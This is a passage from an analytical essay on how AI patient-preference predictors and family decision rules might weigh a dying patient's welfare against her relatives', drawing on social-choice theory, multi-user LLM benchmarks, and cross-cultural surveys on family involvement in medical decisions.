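The weight *a* is how much the mother cares about her daughter's welfare compared with her own. Someone else sets the weight *w*. In a larger family, each relative would have a separate weight.

On the self-regarding score, home treatment gets 6 points and the hospice gets 4. On the full score, the mother prefers the hospice when 4 + 7*a* is greater than 6 + *a*, or when *a* is greater than 1/3. She loses 2 points by moving and her daughter gains 6, so she will move only if she values each of her daughter's points at more than a third of one of her own. The family score switches to the hospice at the same threshold, when *w* passes 1/3.

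If *a* and *w* are both 0.5, the two formulas are identical. Two programs could then run the same code on the same numbers and both recommend the hospice, even though their designers disagree about who sets the weight. Nobody could tell from the output which program modeled the mother and which modeled the family.

The weight *a* is a fact about the mother, so a system can get it wrong and she can correct it. Nothing about the mother could show that *w* is wrong, because it expresses someone else's view of how much her daughter ought to count. Under Hardwig's principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, *w* would be 1 and the hospice would win 11 to 7. Fan's familism is harder to fit into the formula, because he would first ask whether the mother's 6 and 4 describe what is good for her at all.

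The difference also shows when the mother changes her mind. Suppose she falls out with her daughter and *a* drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Her full score now favours home treatment by 6.1 to 4.7, while a family score with *w* at 0.5 still favours the hospice.

The full score also depends on what the mother believes about her daughter. Suppose *a* is 0.5, but she thinks her daughter would be equally content either way, at 5 points each. She will choose home treatment, by 8.5 to 6.5. If her daughter admitted the real scores, the same mother would choose the hospice, by 7.5 to 6.5. A P4 trained on her old messages could learn the weight correctly and still predict a choice based on a mistake about her daughter. Estimating *a* better would not fix this, but an honest conversation between the two women might, which is a point in favour of the relational position.

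### Counting the daughter twice

Now suppose *a* is 0.2, so the mother's full scores are 6.2 for home treatment and 5.4 for the hospice. A developer who wants to count both women equally asks each of them what she wants. He takes the mother's full scores and adds the daughter's own scores, which gives 7.2 for home treatment and 12.4 for the hospice. In symbols:

(M + 0.2D) + D = M + 1.2D

He meant to give the daughter's welfare a weight of 1 but gave it 1.2, because he counted it once through her own answer and again through her mother's.

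The mistake does not change the answer here, since the hospice also wins at a weight of 1, but it can when the weights are closer to the threshold. Suppose the family agrees that the daughter's welfare should count a quarter as much as her mother's, because her mother is the one who is ill. If the developer uses the mother's self-regarding scores, home treatment wins by 6.25 to 5.75. If he uses her full scores, which include her concern for her daughter, the daughter's weight rises to 0.45 and the hospice wins by 7.15 to 6.45. The mother would then be in a hospice even though she preferred home treatment and the family's rule, correctly applied, would have led to it.

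The daughter may care about her mother too, with a weight of *b*. Adding both full scores gives (1 + *b*)M + (1 + *a*)D. If *a* and *b* are equal, M and D get the same weight, and the ranking is what the developer intended. If they are unequal, the person who receives more concern than she gives gets more weight.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, the endorsement theorist) raised this problem about governments in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities a person enjoys, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He later imagined a community that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible and counts everyone's equally. Many members adore Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If the government counts that wish, Sarah will get much more than she otherwise would, roughly as if the constitution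 had openly given her preferences double weight. In the same way, counting a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less would put Jews at a disadvantage. Dworkin concluded that a government should exclude external preferences when it justifies its decisions by adding up what people want.

H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody is counted twice in Sarah's case, and that ignoring her admirers' wishes undercounts them. Dworkin replied that "double counting" had only been a summary of his argument. He argued that adding up preferences is supposed to treat people as equals, and cannot do so while giving effect to the view that some people should count for more. He granted that Hart would have a point about votes, because someone who used her only vote to help Sarah would lose her say altogether if officials threw it away.

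The mother's concern for her daughter is an external preference in Dworkin's sense, but his argument against counting such preferences was about public decisions. It would be absurd to tell her to ignore her daughter's interests when she chooses her own care. The argument does apply when someone else adds up the family's scores, because the daughter's interests can then be counted twice. A developer can avoid this by using the mother's full score when it is the only one, and her self-regarding score when her daughter's score is added separately.

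This has a drawback, because it removes generosity from the sum. Suppose the mother's *a* is 0.5 and she prefers the hospice, by 7.5 to 6.5, because she wants to spare her daughter. Her brothers think that a good daughter nurses her mother, and they set *w* at 0.2. The family score then favors keeping the mother at home, by 6.2 to 5.4. A score meant to represent the family can therefore favor placing a heavier burden on a relative than the patient wants.

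Self-regarding scores are also hard to collect. People are used to saying what they want overall, and a mother may find it strange or impossible to say what she would want if her daughter's life did not matter to her.

### What a choice reveals

This section has so far treated the weights as known. A system that infers preferences has to estimate them from what people do, and more than one set of weights can explain a single choice.

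If the mother chooses the hospice, an observer who assumes that she acts on her full score will conclude that *a* is above 1/3. But a mother whose *a* is only 0.1 might also choose it. Her full scores are 6.1 for home treatment and 4.7 for the hospice, so she prefers to stay at home by 1.4 points. She will still choose the hospice if refusing it would bring family displeasure, such as weeks of cold silence, that she would count as a loss of more than 1.4 points.

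Let *c* be the number of points the mother loses through displeasure. She goes to the hospice whenever *c* is greater than 2 − 6*a*. If she cares nothing for her daughter's welfare, *c* must be more than 2, but if *a* is 0.3, *c* only has to be more than 0.2. Her choice rules out only the combinations of *a* and *c* below that line. Both could also be zero if the observer has the 6 and the 4 wrong because the mother dislikes being nursed at home.

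An economist could object that the mother's choice does reveal what she prefers among the options she actually has, since staying at home with an angry daughter may well be worse for her than the hospice. That is true while she is awake to notice the anger. If she later loses consciousness, her daughter's displeasure can no longer hurt her, and her reason for choosing the hospice is gone. A P4 that had learned from her earlier choices would still predict the hospice.

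Recording more choices helps to distinguish concern from pressure only if something changes that affects the two differently. Suppose the local authority pays for a carer, and the daughter's score for home treatment rises from 1 to 6. Two mothers who both chose the hospice before would now choose differently. The one with an *a* of 0.4 and no pressure on her switches to home treatment, by 8.4 to 6.8. The one with an *a* of 0.1 who faces 2.5 points of displeasure still picks the hospice, by 4.7 to 4.1. This comparison assumes that the daughter's displeasure stays the same after the carer arrives, which it might not. A clinician may learn more by talking to the mother alone than from any number of recorded choices.

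### Ways of combining the scores

A weighted sum is only one aggregation rule. In 1950, John Nash proposed another for two people who are bargaining. His rule multiplies their gains over what each would get if they failed to agree, and picks the option with the largest product. An option that leaves someone with almost no gain does badly under this rule. A third rule prioritizes the worst-off person by picking the option whose lowest individual score is highest.

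The rules give these results with equal weights and a fallback worth 0 to both women. The last column uses a different pair, in which the mother scores home treatment 9 and the hospice 4, and her daughter scores them 2 and 5.

| Rule | Original pair: home, hospice | Different pair: home, hospice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7, 11 | 11, 9 |
| Nash product | 6, 28 | 18, 20 |
| Worst-off first | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |

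All the rules favour the hospice in the original case, so the answer there depends on whether the daughter's welfare counts at all. For the other pair, the sum favours home treatment because the mother gains 5 points and her daughter loses only 3. The other rules favour the hospice because home treatment leaves the daughter with just 2 points.

The rules also need different information. A sum requires the mother's points and her daughter's points to be worth the same. If the daughter doubles all her scores without any change in her preferences, the threshold for *w* falls from 1/3 to 1/6. There is no agreed way to check whether one person's 7 means as much as another's, so a weight that looks fair can still favor the person who uses bigger numbers. The mother makes this comparison herself in the full score, but someone else has to make it for her in a family score.

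The Nash product avoids that difficulty. Doubling the daughter's scores gives 12 against 56, and the ranking stays the same. But the result depends heavily on the fallback. If the mother has the right to stay at home whatever her daughter thinks, home treatment is the fallback. The hospice would leave her 2 points worse off, so under Nash's rule there is no bargain to make and she stays at home. Someone therefore has to decide who has authority before calculating the product.

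To put the worst-off person first, a designer must know who that is. The daughter scores lowest if the numbers cover only this decision, but she is healthy and may live another forty years, while her mother is dying. If the designer adds 10 points to both of the daughter's scores to reflect the rest of her life, the mother becomes the worse off under either option, and the rule recommends home treatment, which is best for her. Adding these points doesn't change which option has the higher sum, since it raises both sums equally.

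A developer who picks one of these rules because it sounds neutral may therefore have settled the case between mother and daughter without noticing.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Many families could not supply scores. The mother may know that she prefers home treatment, but not by how many points. A system could work from rankings alone, but it would then be subject to the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

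Suppose there are at least three options, and the system has to produce a consistent group ranking whatever the members' own rankings turn out to be. Arrow added some modest-looking demands:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so should the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how the members rank those two.
- No member's ranking should prevail every time, regardless of what the others want.

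He proved that no rule can meet all of these demands.

Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Suppose the family now includes a son and is also considering a nursing home.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Home | Hospice | Nursing home |
| Daughter | Hospice | Nursing home | Home |
| Son | Nursing home | Home | Hospice |

The relatives prefer home to the hospice, the hospice to the nursing home, and the nursing home to home, each by two votes to one, so the family has no top choice. If they compare the options in pairs and drop the loser each time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The health council's votes on vaccination were inconsistent in a similar way, but the problem there arose from voting on reasons rather than options.

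The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, though two people who disagree will then tie. It also does not apply if the system has scores that it can compare between people, which is why a weighted sum can satisfy the same conditions. The theorem does not show that families cannot decide, since they can talk until somebody's ranking changes.

Arrow used the word "dictator" for a group member whose ranking always prevails. By that definition, letting a patient's own ranking settle her treatment is a dictatorship, though a consistent one. An individualist has no reason to object, because on that view the mother should decide where she spends her final months. The theorem is a problem mainly for people who think the family should decide and hope to use a voting rule to determine its decision.

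### Bargaining weights

Economists have tried to infer something like *w* from what households do. Their older models treated a household as one person with one set of preferences, which implies that partners pool their money and spend it the same way whichever of them receives it. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's, which is evidence that couples did not simply pool their income and spend it as one person.

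From 1988, Pierre-André Chiappori and others developed an alternative called the collective model. It gives each household member separate preferences and assumes only that they reach an efficient outcome, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Under standard assumptions, the household acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that reflect their bargaining power.

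To find the weights, an economist looks for something that changes a member's power without changing anyone's tastes or the household's total income, such as a change in divorce law or in which parent receives a benefit. The economist also needs goods that only one member uses, such as a woman's coat. If the household buys more of the wife's goods after her share of the income rises, her weight has probably risen. This method is usually better at measuring changes in the weights than their starting values.

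It also has trouble separating power from affection. Suppose the mother has four-fifths of the bargaining power and an *a* of 0.1, while her daughter has the remaining fifth and gives her mother's welfare no weight. The household then acts on this sum:

0.8(M + 0.1D) + 0.2D = 0.8M + 0.28D

That ranks the options as M + 0.35D would. Since 0.35 is above 1/3, the mother goes to the hospice. A different mother with all the power and an *a* of 0.35 would also go. The economist would see the same behaviour in both cases, even though the first mother partly gave way to her daughter and the second chose freely and generously.

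Even a perfectly measured bargaining weight would only show who tends to get their way. In the Taiwanese family with the disputed water heater, Brandon turns the temperature back down and Ashley puts up with it, so an economist would infer that he has a high weight. If a smart heater used that weight to choose the temperature, it would favour him because he already tended to get his way.

### Assistants with several users

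*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 language models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark for assistants that serve more than one person. It defines the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within rules about who can overrule whom and who may see what. This is the same calculation as the family score, extended to more people, and the weights are "externally specified".

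The users are simulated office workers with authority levels from 1 to 10. In one test, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt work on a new model, and an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on his blog. The assistant must list which instructions it accepts and then carry them out. Its selection score falls if it accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 97.3 out of 100 for selection and 93.4 for carrying out the instructions correctly. Most models were worse at carrying out instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62 per cent.

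The rule in this test is stricter than any ordinary weight because it always puts the senior person's request first, no matter how much more the conflicting request matters to the junior person. If the mother outranked her daughter in this way, the mother would stay at home even if she gained only a tenth of a point by doing so, however many points her daughter lost.

In another test, the assistant guards private information, such as a salary database that a human resources director may consult and an engineer may not. Some users lie about their authority to gain access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more useful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. This matters for any family system that lets relatives speak to it alone. A daughter might admit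 in confidence that she cannot face another year of caring, and an assistant that kept this private at first might reveal it to her mother several conversations later.

In the last test, the assistant has to arrange a meeting among people with different free times. GLM-5.3, the best model at this, succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases overall, with 85.2 per cent when people disclosed all their constraints at the start and 75.0 per cent when they disclosed only some. Weaker models sometimes announced a time without asking everyone. Relatives discussing a hospice are likely to hold back more than colleagues arranging a meeting, so success rates would probably be lower for families.

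Muses-Bench mostly measures whether a model can obey a set of priorities it is given. Yang and colleagues do not recommend a fixed hierarchy for real use. They think authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A good score is therefore some evidence that an assistant could apply a family's rule once the family had one, but it is not evidence about what the rule should be, which is what familists and individualists disagree about.

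### Simulating a household

In *PEMAND*, Sun, Sameen and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts what a household will do by having language-model agents act out a family discussion. Each agent plays one member, using a profile that the system writes from survey data. The profile covers the person's attitudes, their obligations to others in the household, and practical limits such as how many cars the family shares. Practical limits override obligations, which override personal wishes.

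The agents first make separate proposals and then take turns discussing them. A moderator agent rejects remarks that are out of character or impossible. If the members still disagree when the rounds run out, the program takes the median of their final answers for numerical questions, or a majority vote for yes-or-no questions.

Sun and colleagues compared the predictions with American survey records. For household trips in the Puget Sound region, the average error was 1.99 trips, against 2.75 for the best conventional model. The predictions were within two trips of the actual number for 78 per cent of households, against 59 per cent. Accuracy in predicting whether a household would move was 79 per cent, against 74 per cent for the best alternative.

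The negotiation itself seems to have contributed little of this improvement. When the researchers added components one at a time on the Puget Sound data, unmoderated discussion cut the error only from 3.10 to 3.05 trips. Adding a moderator cut it to 2.59. The rest of the improvement came from further training on simulated discussions, selected partly because they ended close to what real households had done. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly checked the outcomes and whether agents stayed in character, and leave bargaining dynamics to later work. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the simulated discussions resemble real ones.

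PEMAND predicts a family's behaviour but does not represent who has the authority to decide. If fathers usually get their way in the survey data, they will also usually get their way in the most accurate simulation. The fallback vote is convenient for prediction, but it would serve the mother and daughter badly as a decision rule. It would tie whenever they disagreed, and it would not reflect that one of them has 6 points at stake and the other has 2.

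### One person who wants different things

The models discussed so far give each person a single set of scores, but people often leave contradictory records. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a separate team from the one behind Muses-Bench) presents 541 test cases in which an assistant's memories of one user conflict and nothing in them resolves the conflict. In some cases, the user's preference depends on context that the request leaves out, such as who else will be present. In others, the user keeps starting and abandoning a habit, or two sources disagree, as when a written insurance policy conflicts with an exception someone granted orally.

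Since there is no single right answer, two other language models marked each response out of 20, based on whether it noticed the conflict, explained it, avoided overconfidence, asked a useful question and stuck to the recorded facts. Of the five models tested, the best scored below 15. All five were weakest at asking for clarification. They often described a conflict accurately and then gave firm advice anyway.

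Simple rules for picking a winner did not solve the problem. On the context cases, a majority vote among the memories was tied 28 per cent of the time. Results were better when the model first had to choose an approach, such as asking a question, giving conditional advice or suggesting a reversible trial. All three models tested this way became better at matching their advice to the uncertainty, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score hardly changed.

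The researchers also tested four systems that extract memories from long conversations. These systems lost some of the conflicts before the assistant could reason about them. The best system preserved the whole conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases, and the worst in 46.2 per cent.

These cases bear on the inference problem even though they involve no dispute between relatives and no family authority. Suppose the mother tells her friends that she wants to stay at home and tells her daughter that she would prefer the hospice. She might be hiding her wishes from her daughter, or she might be complaining to her friends about a sacrifice she has sincerely decided to make. A system that kept only her latest or most frequent remark would lose the conflict between her statements, which is the best sign that there is something to ask her about.

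## What patients and families say they want

A clinician could ask the mother what she meant by telling her friends one thing and her daughter another. Since the early 1990s, researchers have asked thousands of patients and relatives similar questions. Some concern treatment, such as whether a patient would want dialysis if she had advanced dementia. Others concern how decisions should be made, and these mix the question of who should decide with the separate question of what that person should base the decision on. For example, a woman can want her husband to decide for her and also want him to choose what she would have chosen.

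### How much leeway patients would give

In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues reported interviews with 150 American dialysis patients, all able to decide for themselves. They asked each patient whether he would want dialysis to continue if he developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway his doctor and surrogate should have to override his answer if they thought that would be best for him. Thirty-nine per cent of the patients would give no leeway, 19 per cent a little, 11 per cent a lot and 31 per cent complete leeway.

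Two patients could therefore both say "stop the dialysis", one meaning it as an order and the other as a suggestion. This difference would not appear on a form that records only treatments, or in the output of a P4 that predicts only treatments, even if its predictions were always right.

Christina Puchalski and colleagues found patients even more willing to hand over the decision. Their 2000 paper used two large American studies of hospital patients, one of seriously ill adults and one of people aged 80 and over. The patients had said whether they would want resuscitation. They had also said whether, if they could no longer decide, they would want doctors to follow that preference or would rather their family and doctor decided. Of the seriously ill patients, 504 of 646 (78 per cent) chose family and doctor, as did 363 of the 513 older patients (71 per cent).

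These figures give only limited support for letting families decide, because the question grouped the family with the doctor and the answers don't show which of them the patients trusted. Some patients may have expected their relatives to apply the patients' own wishes to circumstances the patients could not foresee. All of them also believed the decision was theirs to delegate, so an individualist can accept their choice.

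In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard and colleagues review later surveys of patients, which suggest that many do want their relatives to be guided by their wishes. Patients mainly want to get the treatment they would choose, to spare their families and to keep their families involved. When these aims conflict, most prefer the procedure that best predicts their treatment preferences to the one that causes their family least stress. Making the decision can do relatives lasting harm. In one study the paper cites, a third of surrogates of intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82 per cent of those who had made end-of-life decisions.

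### Differences between and within cultures

In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey of 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centres in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The percentages below are the share of respondents who agreed with each statement.

| | A patient should be told of a cancer that has spread | A patient should be told that an illness is terminal | The patient should decide about life support |
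|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88 | 63 | 60 |
| European American | 87 | 69 | 65 |
| Mexican American | 65 | 48 | 41 |
| Korean American | 47 | 35 | 28 |

Korean and Mexican Americans were more likely than European Americans to think that the family should decide about life support. The differences are large, but a hospital that relied on them would make many mistakes. If it assumed that all Korean Americans wanted the family to decide, it would be wrong about the 28 per cent who thought the patient should, and if it assumed that all European Americans wanted the patient to decide, it would be wrong about 35 per cent of them.

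A more recent Chinese study separates stages of a decision that the Los Angeles survey combined. *Examining cancer patient preferences during three stages of decision making* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,422 cancer patients at four large hospitals. Ninety-three per cent had a strong preference for exchanging information and 95.8 per cent for discussing their treatment, but only 61.7 per cent had a strong preference for controlling the decision. When asked about their families, patients most often chose an equal share in the decision, followed by family-led and then patient-led decisions.

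Almost all of these Chinese patients wanted to know about their illness and discuss it, which they could not do if their relatives hid the diagnosis. The last result therefore does not show that they were happy for relatives to take over. The 38 per cent without a strong wish for control were not necessarily leaving decisions to their families. *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients*, a 2026 interview study of people with bladder cancer, found that some took an active part while others handed the decision over, often to their doctors. Those who had already learned something from relatives or friends were more confident about taking part, as a relational theorist would expect.

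Yan and colleagues also found that 15.5 per cent of patients had more or less family involvement than they expected. These patients were less likely than others to want control. They might have stopped wanting it after relatives took over, or relatives might have taken over because the patients seemed not to want it. Patients answered the survey only once, so the results cannot show which explanation is correct.

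Two studies elsewhere offered people a more direct choice. *Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions* (2018) covers 133 cancer patients at an Indian hospital. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education company, Yakhlaf and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of 1,175 people in Belgium to imagine having various illnesses. The figures are percentages.

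| | Patient decides | Patient and family decide together | Family decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, cancer | 21 | 66 | 13 |
| Belgium, skin cancer | 77 | 21 | 1 |
| Belgium, mild depression | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| Belgium, severe depression | 71 | 26 | 3 |

Culture probably explains part of the gap between the countries, but the Indian respondents had cancer and the Belgians were imagining it. Illness also matters, since the same Belgians were more willing to share the decision if their depression was severe. A process preference stated years earlier, with a minor complaint in mind, may be a poor guide to what someone wants in intensive care. In both countries, few people wanted the family to decide without them.

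Belgians who lived with a partner, had a migration background or were Christian tended to want more family involvement, and those with more education tended to want less. In China, too, preferences varied with age, education, income and type of cancer. A system could use such facts to guess how much a patient wants her family involved, but it would be guessing her preferences about the decision process in the same way a PPP guesses her preferences about treatment.

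### Caregivers who would want to be told

In 2018, Li, Walker and Nie interviewed 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing for *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (2025). They asked about family-oriented informed consent, in which relatives decide what a competent patient is told and make the final decision about treatment. When participants spoke as caregivers, most in all three groups thought this approach was better for patients. Li and colleagues report that when participants imagined being the patient, most thought they would be better off with the information and a chance to decide.

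Participants who favoured the practice usually cited psychological resilience, the mental strength to bear bad news. They feared that a fragile patient would stop eating, refuse treatment or end her life. One man said that his uncle could barely walk while he thought he had stomach cancer, but said he was hungry as soon as he heard it was gastritis. A caregiver admitted that she could not know whether a patient wanted the truth, because families do not discuss this with the patient, but she thought it safer to say nothing.

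One woman's remarks show both viewpoints. She had leukaemia, but her husband told her only that she had "some problems" and would recover with infusions. Believing him, she turned down a bone marrow transplant at each course of treatment. She learned the truth more than a year after her diagnosis and accepted the transplant. She thought she would have recovered much faster if she had known earlier. She had asked her doctor to speak to her directly, saying that her husband was no more resilient than she was. Yet, speaking of patients in general, she said that if a patient had "a weak mind" or would refuse treatment to avoid being a burden, the family should decide.

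She may have thought she was stronger than most patients. If many people think this way, they will want the truth for themselves but protection for others, and relatives will keep withholding news that most patients would want to hear. A familist could reply that people overestimate their own courage, and that relatives are better judges of what a frightened person can bear. Some patients in the study did prefer not to talk about their illness. But caregivers were mostly guessing, and guessing kept them from finding out whether they were right.

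Chinese medical trainers showed the same split years earlier. In *Found in Translation* (2009), a report on a course in communication skills, trainers explained that a doctor in China should tell the family first and let them decide how to handle the patient. When the course leaders asked the trainers what they would want as patients, 48 of 49 wanted to hear the news directly. One added that this would not happen, "because in China no one would approach me first".

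The Tianjin and Beijing sample was small, and 11 of the 13 patients were women. It came from eight leading hospitals in two very large cities, so it offers little evidence about the countryside. *Because this is my body* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2026), a second paper on the same interviews, notes that participants who wanted to decide for themselves spoke of a patient's rights and autonomy. It also reports that professionals were torn and that practical pressures, including violence against medical staff, help to keep the practice going. Most thought that patients should have the final say, but would usually keep quiet if the family asked them to. Doctors who obey a family may therefore be protecting themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what anyone thinks is right.

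Secrecy also affects whom researchers can ask. *Hospice preference of the family decision-makers for cancer patients in China* (2022), a study in an eastern Chinese city, excluded patients because an interview might have revealed a diagnosis that relatives were hiding. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 77 of 124 cancer patients did not know their diagnosis before chemotherapy. A survey about cancer can hardly include such patients, so those who answer probably come disproportionately from families that believe in disclosing the diagnosis.

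Zhu (2025) studied the families of late-stage cancer patients in Shanghai and found that filial piety, responsibility and care led relatives to take part in decisions together. Zhu also describes a lasting tension between collective decisions and patients' autonomy as awareness of individual rights grows and traditional families break up. These findings show that Confucian values still move relatives to act, but the patients may not have welcomed their involvement. Given the Beijing interviews, it would be rash to rely on the relatives' accounts to judge whether they did.

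### What surrogates and doctors think of predictors

Howard and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Wendler, Rid and others in which a majority of patients supported using a PPP, provided that it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. They then asked 26 surrogates, the people who would have to use it, for their views. The interviewees were recruited through four American hospitals before the Covid-19 pandemic, and each had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years.

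Twenty-one of the 26 supported the idea, on the same condition about accuracy. A woman who had long made decisions for her husband called the prediction a road map and said it was better than starting with a blank sheet. Another, married for over 60 years, found it reassuring that other people had contributed to the tool, because it meant she was "not alone in this mess". Some recommended the tool for others but felt they didn't need it themselves, since they already knew what the patient wanted.

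Among the five who did not support it, some thought that a surrogate should choose what is medically best, whatever the patient would have chosen. One feared that an algorithm would discriminate against minorities. Another doubted that it could help patients who had nobody close enough to know how to fill in the answers. Several interviewees, including supporters, worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny people expensive care. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees were African American, and Howard and colleagues note that African Americans are more likely to suspect health systems of limiting the treatment they can get.

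Supporters and critics largely agreed that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the tool. Howard and colleagues see a fundamental conflict between this view and earlier surveys, in which patients gave priority to their own preferences. If most patients want the most accurate method, a surrogate who declines to look at an accurate prediction is going against their wishes.

That seems too strong for the evidence. The researchers compared 26 surrogates, chosen for convenience, with patients in other studies who had answered different questions. Most of the patients in Puchalski's study wanted their family and doctor to decide, and might well have let them decide whether to use a PPP too. Still, a patient and surrogate could easily disagree, and Howard and colleagues sensibly suggest finding out beforehand. Directives could ask people whether they would want a PPP and what standard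 their surrogate should follow. If the patient and surrogate could not agree, the patient might choose a different surrogate.

Doctors are warier. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports a German survey in which 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists considered hypothetical software that predicts a patient's preferences from medical records. They were sceptical but did not reject it outright, and they viewed human ethics counselling much more favourably. Of the 394 who wrote comments, 146 feared that the software would dehumanise decisions, 55 that doctors would rely on it too much and 46 that it would be wrong, while 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones.

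Some also worried about objectivity, because patients are entitled to make irrational choices. One doctor pointed out that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. This is a serious problem for a PPP built from a survey of the general public, since most respondents would be imagining a condition they had never had. Another doctor valued ethics counselling because it makes staff and relatives pause and ask whether the patient would want what they are doing. They might skip this step if they had a quick prediction.

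The doctors were giving opinions about a tool none of them had used. Their opinions help predict whether hospitals would adopt it, but they aren't evidence of what patients want. The surrogates, who had much more at stake personally, were much more enthusiastic.

### An agent trained by its own patient

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 40 and over tried something closer to a P4. Most had close family or friends with a life-limiting illness, and six participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Each participant told a program based on the language model GPT-4o which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios in which their health declined, from a treatable infection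 to a final illness with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each scenario, they said whether they would want resuscitation before seeing the program's recommendation and its reasons.

Participants agreed with the program's recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7 per cent), but it had matched their original choices in only 56 (about 75 per cent). In the other nine of the 65, participants had just chosen the opposite and accepted the recommendation after reading the reasons for it. The National University of Singapore's project page gives the same 86.7 per cent figure for its P4 prototype, and some of the researchers work there, so both may refer to the same test.

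In those nine people-and-scenario pairs, the program may have helped participants see what followed from their own values. One woman said she did not know how to speak for herself and that the program gave her words for what she was feeling. But its fluent reasons may instead have persuaded participants, in which case an agent that later "defended" a patient's wishes would partly be defending its own suggestions. Another participant, however, complained that the program was too agreeable and should have challenged him.

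In the discussions afterwards, some participants wanted protection from their relatives. One said she would trust the program over a doctor to decide, and that it might be better than relatives "that want you to live no matter what". Another hoped that doctors would follow the wishes she had recorded while clear-minded, without letting emotions interfere. A man described panicking in his mother's last hours and giving the doctor the wrong instructions, although she had told him she wanted a quiet death. An agent with a record of her wish might have helped both of them.

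Others wanted people to stay in charge. Several of the participants Sim and colleagues quote wanted a human to approve the decision, though none said outright that relatives should make it. One trusted only the doctor. Another thought families would still expect doctors to consult them, because they might need closure, and a third said a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a bot. Some of these participants had agreed with most of the bot's recommendations, so they were not objecting to its accuracy. They cared about how the decision was made, and no improvement in prediction would satisfy that preference.

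One widow fits neither group. She chose resuscitation in four of the five scenarios, even though she knew it often fails, so that her children would know they had tried and would not feel guilty. An agent that ignored her family's feelings in order to protect her would get her wishes wrong.

### What a survey can settle

Surveys can correct false claims about what people want. The evidence from Beijing, Tianjin and the four-hospital survey makes it doubtful that Chinese patients generally prefer family consent, although many do want their relatives to share the decision. Li and colleagues note that defenders of family consent in China often say patients prefer it. Surveys can also help set a default for people who never said how they wanted decisions made. If most people like S want their husband and parents to decide together, that is a reason to start with that arrangement.

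These survey figures cannot show who has authority. For an individualist, each patient's answer governs only her own care, so the 61.7 per cent of Chinese cancer patients with a strong wish for control cannot settle the matter for the others, or be overruled by them. A doctor who can ask the patient herself has little use for the percentage. Fan could accept every figure and still hold that the family shares authority, because he derives that authority from the nature of the family and not from how many people favour it.

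Researchers also have to decide whom to survey. They should ask people what they would want as patients if the decision belongs to the patient, but caregivers' answers matter too if it belongs to the family. In Beijing and Tianjin, the answers people gave as patients and as caregivers were opposite, often even when the same person gave both, so anyone who relies on only one set has already assumed who should decide.

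Even a patient's answer about herself may be ambiguous. Ruth, whose husband makes her medical decisions, would tick "family decides", and so might a woman who trusts her sisters completely but could overrule them at any time. The researchers would count the two answers as the same.

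## Telling concern for relatives from pressure by them

Even when a patient gives a reason for a choice, the reason can be ambiguous. Suppose Joan, who is 74, has kidney failure and needs dialysis in hospital three times a week. Without it, she may die within weeks. She lives with her son Martin and his wife, and Martin would have to take time off work to drive her. Joan tells a nurse that she will go without dialysis because she doesn't want to be a burden.

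Joan may love Martin and care more about his job than about a few more years of life. She may fear that he would come to resent her, although he has never complained. She may have put the men in her family first since she was a girl, so it hardly occurs to her to ask one of them for help. Or Martin may have told her that if she starts dialysis, she can find somewhere else to live.

Joan's case is difficult for all three positions. An individual model would record that Joan prefers to go without dialysis, which might be Martin's preference rather than hers. A relational model would bring in the people who help her decide, including Martin, who may be the person she needs protection from. A family model would have to treat Martin's view as part of the family's view, even if he had enforced it with a threat.

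### How often patients mention being a burden

Official reports on assisted dying show how often this reason comes up, though they cover people who ask for help to die, not people who decline treatment. In Oregon, the doctor fills in a form after the patient's death and ticks which of seven concerns contributed to the request. Doctors ticked the burden on family, friends or caregivers for about 46 per cent of the people who died under the state's law in 2022. In Canada, the figure for the same year was about 35 per cent, based on what clinicians recorded about each person's suffering.

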